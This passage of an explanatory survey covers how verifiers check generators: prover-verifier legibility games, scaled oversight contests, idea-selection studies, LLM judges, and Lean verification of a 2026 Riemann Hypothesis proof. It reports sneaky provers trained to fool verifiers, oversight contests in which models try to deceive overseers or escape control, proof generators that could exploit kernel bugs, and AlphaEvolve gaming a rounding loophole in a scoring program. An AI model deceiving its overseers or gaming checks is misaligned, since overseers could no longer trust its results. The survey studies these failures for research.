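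People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which suggests that the small verifier and the human judges had similar weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The 45-second limit also matters, because people with more time might be able to judge less readable solutions accurately.

#### A verifier can be too similar to its generator

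The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover became accurate, but people found its solutions hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They can't rule out that better training settings would have solved the problem at both extremes. In this experiment, matching the generator's size was unnecessary and may have been harmful.

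Within the working range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. In separate attacks, newly trained sneaky provers could exploit the verifier that had 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until its fourth round of training, but none could exploit the verifier that had 1/100 of the prover's compute after its first round. Each attack lasted 8,000 training steps, and a longer or different attack might have succeeded.

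The prover and verifier had the same information about each problem, so the game made up for a difference in ability. But it needed an answer key throughout training, to reward the helpful prover for right answers and the sneaky prover for wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

The experiments on debate and legibility each cover a few model sizes or a limited range of them. Engels and colleagues tried to find a general relationship between the capability gap and the success of oversight. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. An overseer rated D points below its opponent wins with probability

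1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At D = 0 this is 50%, and at D = 400 it is about 9%. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues estimated separate overseer and opponent ratings for each model in debate and three other contests. In those three, the opponent tried to deceive the overseer or escape its control.

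Overseers improved with general ability in all four contests, but in some of them the opponents did too, so oversight depends on which side improves faster. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for methods in which extra ability helps the overseer a lot and the opponent very little, as in their debates on TruthfulQA.

#### Oversight in several steps

A large gap might be easier to bridge in stages, as Leike proposes. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works is the product of the chances at each step.

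Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the task favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps both succeed 58% of the time, and four steps all succeed 52% of the time. Intermediate steps therefore help only when the task favours the overseer, and too many steps reduce the benefit.

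For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other contests. The rate for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks one of two debaters at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other contests. All the estimates fall as the gap widens, with debate levelling off near 50%.

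The estimates extrapolate from straight lines fitted to the ratings and treat the steps as independent. If an early overseer fails to notice that the next model is untrustworthy, that model may undermine every later step. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and models trained to deceive might be harder to oversee. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, so a 400-point gap does not measure a difference in problem-solving ability alone.

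## Experiments on choosing among ideas

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers and could count a verifier's mistakes. When someone chooses among ideas for a research project, a product or a circus act, nobody knows yet which ideas are good. A good idea here is a valuable one, and its value may become clear only after months of work. In the experiments on choosing among ideas, a verifier "matches" its generator if it can produce ideas of the same kind.

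### How to measure a choice without an answer key

Researchers use two substitutes for an answer key. One is to ask people who had no part in the choice to rate all the ideas, then check whether the chosen ideas score higher than the rest. The other is to wait for an outcome, such as an audience's reaction or the result of an experiment. Ratings are easier to collect, but the raters may make the same mistakes as the people who chose. Outcomes are harder to dispute but normally exist only for ideas that somebody carried out.

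Familiar stories about bad judgment are misleading because they leave out the rejected ideas that would have failed. United Artists, Universal and Disney all turned down *Star Wars*, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. But nobody keeps a list of the rejected scripts that would have flopped, so we can't tell from this story how well the studios separate hits from failures.

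A study also needs a baseline. Suppose independent raters score a group's 20 ideas at 5 out of 10 on average, and the best idea at 8. Choosing at random would give 5 on average, so if the group's choice scores 5.6, it has captured a fifth of the possible gain. This calculation is rough, because lenient raters probably raised the top-rated idea's score.

### Groups that produce good ideas and choose poorly

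*Productivity Is Not Enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) compared groups that brainstormed together with groups whose members worked alone and then pooled their ideas. The people working alone produced more ideas, and more original ones. But the ideas they selected were no better than those the other groups selected, and the choices were not significantly better than chance. The larger pool gave them no advantage because they couldn't pick out its best ideas.

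In a 2010 follow-up, the same researchers found that people preferred feasible and desirable ideas at the expense of original ones. People told to select creative ideas chose more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices. Some of the apparent failure to select good ideas may therefore be a disagreement about what makes an idea good.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations want a few excellent ideas and have little use for a high average. They say the quality of the ideas a group selects depends on how many it generates, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is 2.0 above it. Going from ten ideas to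 30 therefore helps about as much as increasing the spread in quality by a third, but neither helps a group that chooses at random.

One experiment compared teams that worked together throughout with "hybrid" groups, whose members worked alone first and then met. The hybrid groups generated more and better ideas and were better at judging them. Rietzschel and colleagues had found no such benefit in selecting ideas, so it is uncertain whether working alone first helps people choose good ones.

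### Whether a judge must also be a maker

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) tested this in the circus industry, where performers create acts and managers decide which ones go into shows. The study included 339 professionals (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) and 150 laypeople.

Each participant watched ten videos of acts, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and forecast what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. An audience of another 13,248 people then watched one video each, rated it on a seven-point scale, and could share it or give the performers part of a small cash bonus. Because the audience's videos were also assigned at random, the measured outcomes didn't depend on which acts a manager would have booked.

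Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers did no better than laypeople, and did worse on one measure, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*. People who held both roles were less accurate than creators but more accurate than managers.

The result reversed when creators judged their own acts. They overestimated how much the audience would like their acts, and managers' forecasts were more accurate, as Berg explains in an interview with Abrahams (2021). Creators have the skill to make their acts and know more about them than anyone else, so neither skill nor knowledge guarantees good judgment. Lu and colleagues found something similar in language models, which gained least from checking their own answers.

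#### Novel acts

The creators' advantage came largely from novel acts. Some of these flopped, but others were among the most successful in the study, and managers tended to undervalue them. Adam Grant, who supervised Berg's doctorate, reports in *Run It By Your Peers*, a passage from his book *Originals*, that creators were about twice as accurate as managers and test audiences in predicting how often people would share their peers' videos. He also reports that managers were 56% more likely than creators, and test audiences 55% more likely, to make "major false negatives", which meant ranking a strong, novel act at least five places too low out of ten.

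A manager with hundreds of good acts to choose from can miss many of them without much harm, unless they mostly miss the few best ones.

Berg's explanation is that creators practise both divergent thinking, which searches for new possibilities, and convergent thinking, which evaluates them, while managers practise only convergent thinking, comparing a new act with what succeeded in the past. Most of the managers had once been creators, according to Lee (2016), and Berg suggests that the manager's role had weakened their judgment. But these careers were not assigned at random, so the performers who became managers may have differed from the others all along.

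#### The laboratory experiment

Berg therefore ran a second experiment in which he assigned the roles at random. "Creators" generated ideas for new products, while "managers" described criteria for evaluating such ideas. Everyone then ranked the same four product ideas, which Berg had already tested on consumers. Creators were significantly more likely to put the best idea first.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the task itself probably caused the difference. A short exercise can't make someone a skilled product designer, so the benefit seems to come from having recently generated ideas rather than from being able to generate good ones. However, the best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so the exercise may have only made people like novelty more, without making them better at telling successful novel ideas from unsuccessful ones. Including an unsuccessful novel idea in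 the set would have tested this.

Success can also damage a creator's judgment. INSEAD Knowledge reports that creators with a strong record were especially bad at assessing acts, and attributes this to overconfidence. Berg's abstract, reproduced in Wharton's *Funded Phd Research*, describes a narrower effect: creators lost their advantage over managers if their own poor ideas had previously succeeded. These creators had received misleading feedback, much like a model that learns from a verifier's false positives.

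People also misjudge their own early ideas. In a later study, Berg had participants rank their initial ideas before developing them, and the idea they ranked second tended to turn out best. He thinks promising ideas often start out too abstract for people to see their potential. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) reports that people chose better when they asked why an idea was good instead of how.

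The circus study measured the reactions of people watching short videos online, which may differ from those of a paying audience in a tent. A good circus act is one the public enjoys, so any member of the public has some relevant knowledge. Laypeople would presumably be worse at judging research proposals.

### Model judges and expert reviewers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, applied the method of generating many candidates and selecting a few to research on language models. They restricted the ideas to new ways of prompting a model, on seven topics such as safety, mathematics and bias. Their system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked in three steps:

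1. It read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic.
2. A program removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas per topic. The effective n for selection was therefore 200, and the rate of new ideas was still falling.
3. After the system had expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, the model compared them in pairs over five rounds. Each proposal met others with similar scores and earned a point for every win.

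To compare the results with human work, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human proposals. The human proposals may not have been the writers' best work, because most writers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

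Si himself picked a third set of proposals from the AI system's output. Only 17 of his 49 picks were also among the model's picks. His picks averaged an overall score of 5.34, against 4.85 for the model's, which suggests that a human expert could find better proposals in the same pool. He is only one expert, though, and may share the reviewers' tastes.

#### Little agreement to measure against

Si and colleagues then tested how well various judges could distinguish the quarter of ideas that reviewers rated highest from the quarter they rated lowest. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

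| Judge | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Other expert reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving scores | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, giving scores | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| Reviewer from the "AI Scientist" system | 43.3% |

All the models' percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, so the test probably used about 60 ideas. In that case the best model was fewer than two ideas behind the experts, and none of the models was clearly better or worse than guessing.

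The judges in the table accepted the half of the ideas they scored highest, so an agreement of 53.3% means a TPR of 53.3% and an FPR of 46.7%, a ratio of 1.14. If 10% of ideas were good by the reviewers' standards, filtering with this judge would raise the share to 11.3%. An expert with the same kind of cut-off would raise it to 12.4%.

The same Claude model had done much better on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, identifying the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Reviewers at that conference also agreed with one another more often than reviewers of the new ideas did (71.9% on the measure used in the table). A judge can't agree closely with ratings that are mostly noise, so the low scores on new ideas partly reflect how unreliable the ratings were.

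These models date from 2024. More recently, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that the reliability of LLM judges varies substantially between tasks and needs to be checked against human ratings. It also cites evidence that model-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

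Even perfect agreement with reviewers would show only that a judge can predict their opinions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested those opinions by having researchers carry out the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. AI generated 24 of the ideas and humans wrote the other 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

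| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas had led initially, but the human ideas had higher final averages. None of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea's reviews are averaged into one score. Most are significant when each review counts as a separate data point, but this exaggerates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

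For choosing among ideas, the correlation between the scores of proposals and those of the resulting papers matters more than the averages. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so proposals rated as more exciting tended to lead to papers with lower excitement scores. With so few projects, even −0.32 could easily be chance, and disagreement among reviewers also pushes correlations towards zero. Still, the data give little reason to think that picking the highest-rated proposals would have produced the best projects.

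#### Why the ratings changed

Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the AI idea under review would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage. In the first study, a proposal's overall score correlated strongly with its excitement score (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility score (0.10). The people in Rietzschel and colleagues' experiments had the opposite bias and preferred feasible ideas.

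Some AI proposals also included impractical work. One relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six included human evaluation of the results, which had made at least one proposal more exciting to reviewers, but the researchers replaced it with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

Overoptimisation may also have contributed to the fall, because the model had picked the AI proposals from a large pool by how good they looked on paper. But the study didn't compare selected with unselected AI ideas, so it can't show how much of the fall came from selection.

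The experiment covers only prompting methods, and the final scores are still reviewers' opinions, although better-informed ones. Researchers also spent more time carrying out human ideas, an average of 113 hours compared with 94 for AI ideas.

### Predicting results from earlier results

Si and colleagues suggest training models on past experiments to estimate how well an idea would work before anyone carries it out. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model two methods from published papers and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on thousands of such pairs and let it look up related papers. On language research, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than guessing.

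The trained model was also right on 63.6% of pairs of unpublished ideas, so it had not merely memorised the literature. Its advantage over the experts came from training on the results of earlier work. A verifier of ideas may therefore need records of past successes and failures more than the ability to think of good ideas. But accuracy on pairs is weak evidence of how well the model would pick the best of a thousand ideas, and an idea unlike anything in the records would be harder to judge.

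### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes a system that would depend heavily on such a verifier. People sometimes have ideas while thinking about nothing in particular, and Gwern suggests that the brain may be testing random combinations of memories in the background. A language model could do the same:

1. A program picks two pieces of information at random from a large store.
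2. A generator looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question.
3. A critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program saves the best results in the store, where they can form part of later combinations.

Gwern expects almost all combinations to be useless and guesses that the search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. The proposal assumes that judging is easier than generating, as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up. But a research idea can be harder to judge than a pun, because its value may depend on experiments that nobody has done.

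Gwern gives no figure for how often a connection is valuable. Purely as an illustration, suppose it is one in 10,000, and that the critic accepts half of the valuable ones. Bayes' rule then gives these results for a million connections, of which 100 are valuable:

| FPR | Valuable connections accepted | Worthless connections accepted | Share of the list that is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 49,995 | 0.1% |
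| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.045% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

If an expert is willing to read ten suggestions to find one good one, the critic can accept at most about one in 2,200 worthless connections. If the expert wants half the suggestions to be good, the limit is one in 20,000. The corresponding ratios of true-positive rate to false-positive rate (TPR/FPR) are about 1,100 and 10,000, compared with 1.14 for the best model judge in Si and colleagues' test. That judge accepted half of all ideas, and a stricter cut-off might have raised its ratio, but the test gives no evidence that the ratio would reach the thousands.

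It would also be hard to test whether a critic was good enough. To be 95% confident that its FPR is below 0.005%, a tester would have to run it on about 60,000 connections known to be worthless and find that it rejects every one.

A second critic would help little if it made the same mistakes as the first, as LLM judges often do. If just one worthless connection in 1,000 gets past both critics, the list contains about 1,000 worthless connections, and at most 9% of the list can be valuable.

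Saving the results adds a further risk, because the program would use worthless connections as material for new combinations. With a false positive rate of 1%, a million combinations would add 50 valuable connections and 9,999 worthless ones to the store. Gwern raises the possibility that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", and asks whether results need an outside review before the program saves them.

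The critic can be less selective if the generator starts from more promising pairs. If one connection in 100 were valuable, a ratio of 11 would be enough to produce a list in which one in ten is valuable. Gwern doubts there is an easy way to choose such pairs, because the most important connections may be between the subjects that seem least related.

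## Proof checkers, tests and scoring programs in use

When somebody has written down exactly what counts as correct, an ordinary program can achieve the low false positive rate that Gwern's critic would need. No judge of ideas has come close to that rate in an experiment. A proof checker, test suite or scoring program is far less capable than its generator, since it cannot solve the problems it checks. It only has to apply fixed rules to a complete candidate. The value of its result depends on whether those rules capture what people wanted.

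### How Lean's kernel checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics as code that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. He recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that neither he nor his colleagues expected leading mathematicians to use it.

Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves, much as the number 3 in an ordinary program has the type "integer". This is a complete theorem with its proof:

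```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. For any two statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that does the checking, works through it as follows:

1. Since h proves "p and q", its right half proves q and its left half proves p.
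2. The rule And.intro takes a proof of one statement and a proof of another, and gives a proof of both together. Here it receives a proof of q and then a proof of p, so the result proves "q and p".
3. The kernel compares this result with the statement in the first line. They are the same, so it accepts the theorem.

If the two halves of the second line were swapped, it would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it even though the theorem is true and the fix is obvious. The check doesn't depend on what p and q mean, and the kernel doesn't search for a proof itself. Long proofs consist of many such steps, and later proofs can use any theorem the kernel has accepted.

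People rarely write out every step of a formal proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes how a large program, the elaborator, turns shortcuts into full detail, which the small kernel then checks. In an example on Lean's home page, a single command, `grind`, proves Euler's four-square identity. The command has to find the proof, and it may fail or contain a bug, but the kernel checks whatever it produces. A language model can do the same job as `grind`, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

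Very long proofs are much harder for human referees to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka reports that after four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99% sure" the proof was correct. In 2003, Hales began a project to check the proof by computer, and he finished it in 2014.

Most of that time went into writing the proof in a form that a computer could check, and AI systems have made this step much faster. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to de Moura, Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when someone asked whether AI would help, and a few months later AI did the work in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the system had to supply the formal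 detail but didn't have to discover why the theorem was true.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and its zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Some of its zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part 1/2. Whether he was right is one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

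On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He published the proof in Lean with a four-page note, but no conventional paper. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). One of its five main theorems extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

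Alpöge, who released the proof, could not vouch for every step from his own understanding. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his account that he steered the research towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint (2026) quotes him admitting that he presented a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

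A day later, a joint statement appeared on the Lean community's blog. In it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The statement applied four criteria that Buzzard had published on 12 November, eight days before the announcement:

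1. The formal statement says what the Riemann Hypothesis says.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a flaw in Lean.

#### The checks and how long they took

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of his checks on the day of the announcement. The table gives the main results from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) as of 22:05 UTC.

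| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted all | Finished at about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in the language Rust, on the whole proof | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, another separate kernel, on the whole proof | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
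| lean4lean, a third separate kernel, file by file | Accepted all | Finished at about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's own kernels, on the whole proof in one piece | Still running | One thread each |

A thread is one stream of work on a processor, so the nanoda run used at most 37 hours of processor time and the con-leche run about three and a half. The main difficulty was size, since the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and the con-leche run needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

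Some checkers at first failed to accept parts of the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. A proof checker can therefore have a true positive rate below 100%, but in these cases people could find and fix the cause.

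On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's run of this version took five hours and passed six kernels. A kernel accepts a correct proof even if it is needlessly long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself guessed that most of the original was unnecessary.

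#### What the kernels settled

The kernels established that the five theorems follow from Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, as people do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Mathematicians use these principles routinely.

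Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to verify them. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance that something was wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka.

#### What people had to settle

A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem it is meant to express. Mathlib defines the Riemann Hypothesis in one line: for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

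The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the definition excludes that point. The exclusion may look suspicious, and judging it harmless takes someone who knows both Lean and number theory.

The definition came from Mathlib, not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that added this formal statement of the hypothesis to the library, so experts could examine it before anyone had a proof to defend. The statement is one line long, but it depends on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. The file Sutherland used for comparison, which includes the five statements and the library material behind them, contains 51,692 declarations. Confidence in the definition therefore also depends on the many people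 who have used and corrected the library.

The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. For the other theorems, Rubinstein's verification page explains why the Lean statements express the generalised version.

People also had to decide whether the axioms printed by a program were acceptable. Sutherland compared Mathlib's 8,322 compiled files with the official copies byte by byte to rule out tampering.

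#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic makes Claude and employs Alpöge. According to International Business Times, the company also went public in the week of the announcement. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so the checks may not have been fully independent.

The company's involvement matters little to the validity of the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, outside contributors wrote several of the kernels, and Sutherland published the commands, which anyone with a large enough computer can run. Alpöge's account of the division of work with Claude has no such support, and no proof checker can test it.

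#### What remains unsettled

Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof. According to International Business Times, Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but does not prove any of them outright.

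Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer explanations, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that people also wrote with extensive help from AI. At the start of December, no one had completed an independent human review of them or documented a serious error in the proof. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation but left one essential bound unproved.

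Kirchner and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for correct answers wrote solutions that people could not follow. Lean's kernel also checks only correctness. Making proofs readable takes separate work, and the 76,000-line version is an early part of it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has pointed out that the rules predate AI. General acceptance used to mean that enough experts had read and understood a proof. The institute will have to decide whether it is enough for mathematicians to accept a proof because a kernel has checked it.

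### How a proof checker can be fooled

Someone can submit Lean code that compiles without errors but doesn't prove what its title promises. The guide *Did you prove it?*, from the Lean community, lists several ways this can happen, by accident or on purpose:

- The code proves a different statement. An author can define a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, whatever it means. Lean even allows an author to redefine the whole numbers, so that a statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is a different claim.
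- The code states a result without proving it. Anyone can define the statement "2 + 2 = 5" and give it a name.
- The code assumes what it should prove. The command `axiom` adds a new assumption, which may be false. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* uses it to leave even "2 = 2" unproved.

A user can detect the third problem by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The proof is incomplete if the list includes the axiom that `sorry` adds, and it rests on an extra assumption if the list includes any other axiom outside the standard three.

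An extra axiom can be legitimate if the author declares it. In late November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to further functions, using three outside results as axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed the code uses exactly those three. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches the published theorem it is supposed to express.

Lean's software has two other weaknesses. Lean files are programs, so compiling them runs code that a malicious author could use to interfere with the check. The kernel may also contain a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs.

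These weaknesses matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. A human author is unlikely to find a kernel bug by accident, but a model that generates millions of attempts, or is trained on whether the kernel accepts its proofs, can find one by chance and then be rewarded for using it.

#### Comparator and checkers proved sound

Comparator is a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, and it combines several defences:

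1. People they trust write a "challenge" file. It contains the statements to prove, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and depends only on Mathlib.
2. The tool compares each theorem in the submitted code with the corresponding statement in the challenge. A theorem with the right name and the wrong content fails.
3. It checks that the submission uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the proof through one or more kernels. A sandbox, which is a closed environment, keeps the submitted code from affecting the rest of the computer.

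For the Riemann Hypothesis, checkers worked on an export of the proof, which is plain data and cannot run code. A second tool, a mode of con-leche, repeated the comparison of statements and confirmed all five. Rubinstein could not use the sandbox on his computers when he checked the short version, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

Checking a proof with several kernels protects against bugs because different people wrote the kernels in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. This is better protection than a panel of LLM judges with similar training, but it would not help if the rules that all the kernels implement were flawed.

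The proof checkers con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Like any proof about a program, it also assumes that the computer runs the program correctly.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

None of these defences helps if the people who write the challenge file state the wrong problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. The proof is hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, and community members checked it with verifiers they had built themselves. Superinteressante describes the logic as impeccable but reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

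The false positive rate therefore depends on what counts as a correct output. A careful Lean check has a rate as close to zero as any verifier's when any valid proof of the formal statement counts. If the output must also solve the problem people cared about, the rate depends on how accurately the people who wrote the statement formalized that problem.

This risk is small in pure mathematics because the statements are often short, even when the proofs are very long. A few experts can examine a one-line definition for as long as they like, then use it to check any number of candidate proofs. Software is harder to verify. De Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI may make the proofs cheaper, but somebody still has to write down what the program should do, which was the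 obstacle in Wentworth's example of the contractor.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Some problems have no single right answer, but a program can measure how good an answer is. Google DeepMind built two systems for such problems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. FunSearch works in a loop:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first attempt at a program that solves the problem.
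2. The system takes a few high-scoring programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program that tries to improve on them.
4. The system runs the new program and scores its output. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give an invalid output.
5. It saves the remaining programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

The database holds several separate populations of programs to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. The system periodically clears the weaker half of these populations and restarts them with programs from the stronger half. It uses the scores to choose what the generator sees next, whereas in best-of-n every candidate comes from the same prompt. AlphaEvolve uses the same approach with stronger models and can edit larger pieces of code.

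FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest that mathematicians had previously found contained 496. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the task is to make it as large as possible. In eight dimensions, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 points to choose from. Three different points are on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3.

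Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check the new set by working out the third point for each pair and confirming that it isn't in the set. The set's 512 points form 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in well under a second. Most of the language model's outputs were wrong or unhelpful, but the scoring program could discard them with very little computation.

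The check proves that a set of 512 exists, but not that a set of 513 is impossible, which would require ruling out every set of that size.

#### Loopholes in the scoring program

The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues in 2025, reported that it was very good at finding loopholes in their scoring programs. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Because computers usually round distances, the scoring program accepted distances that differed by a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the corners in almost the same place.

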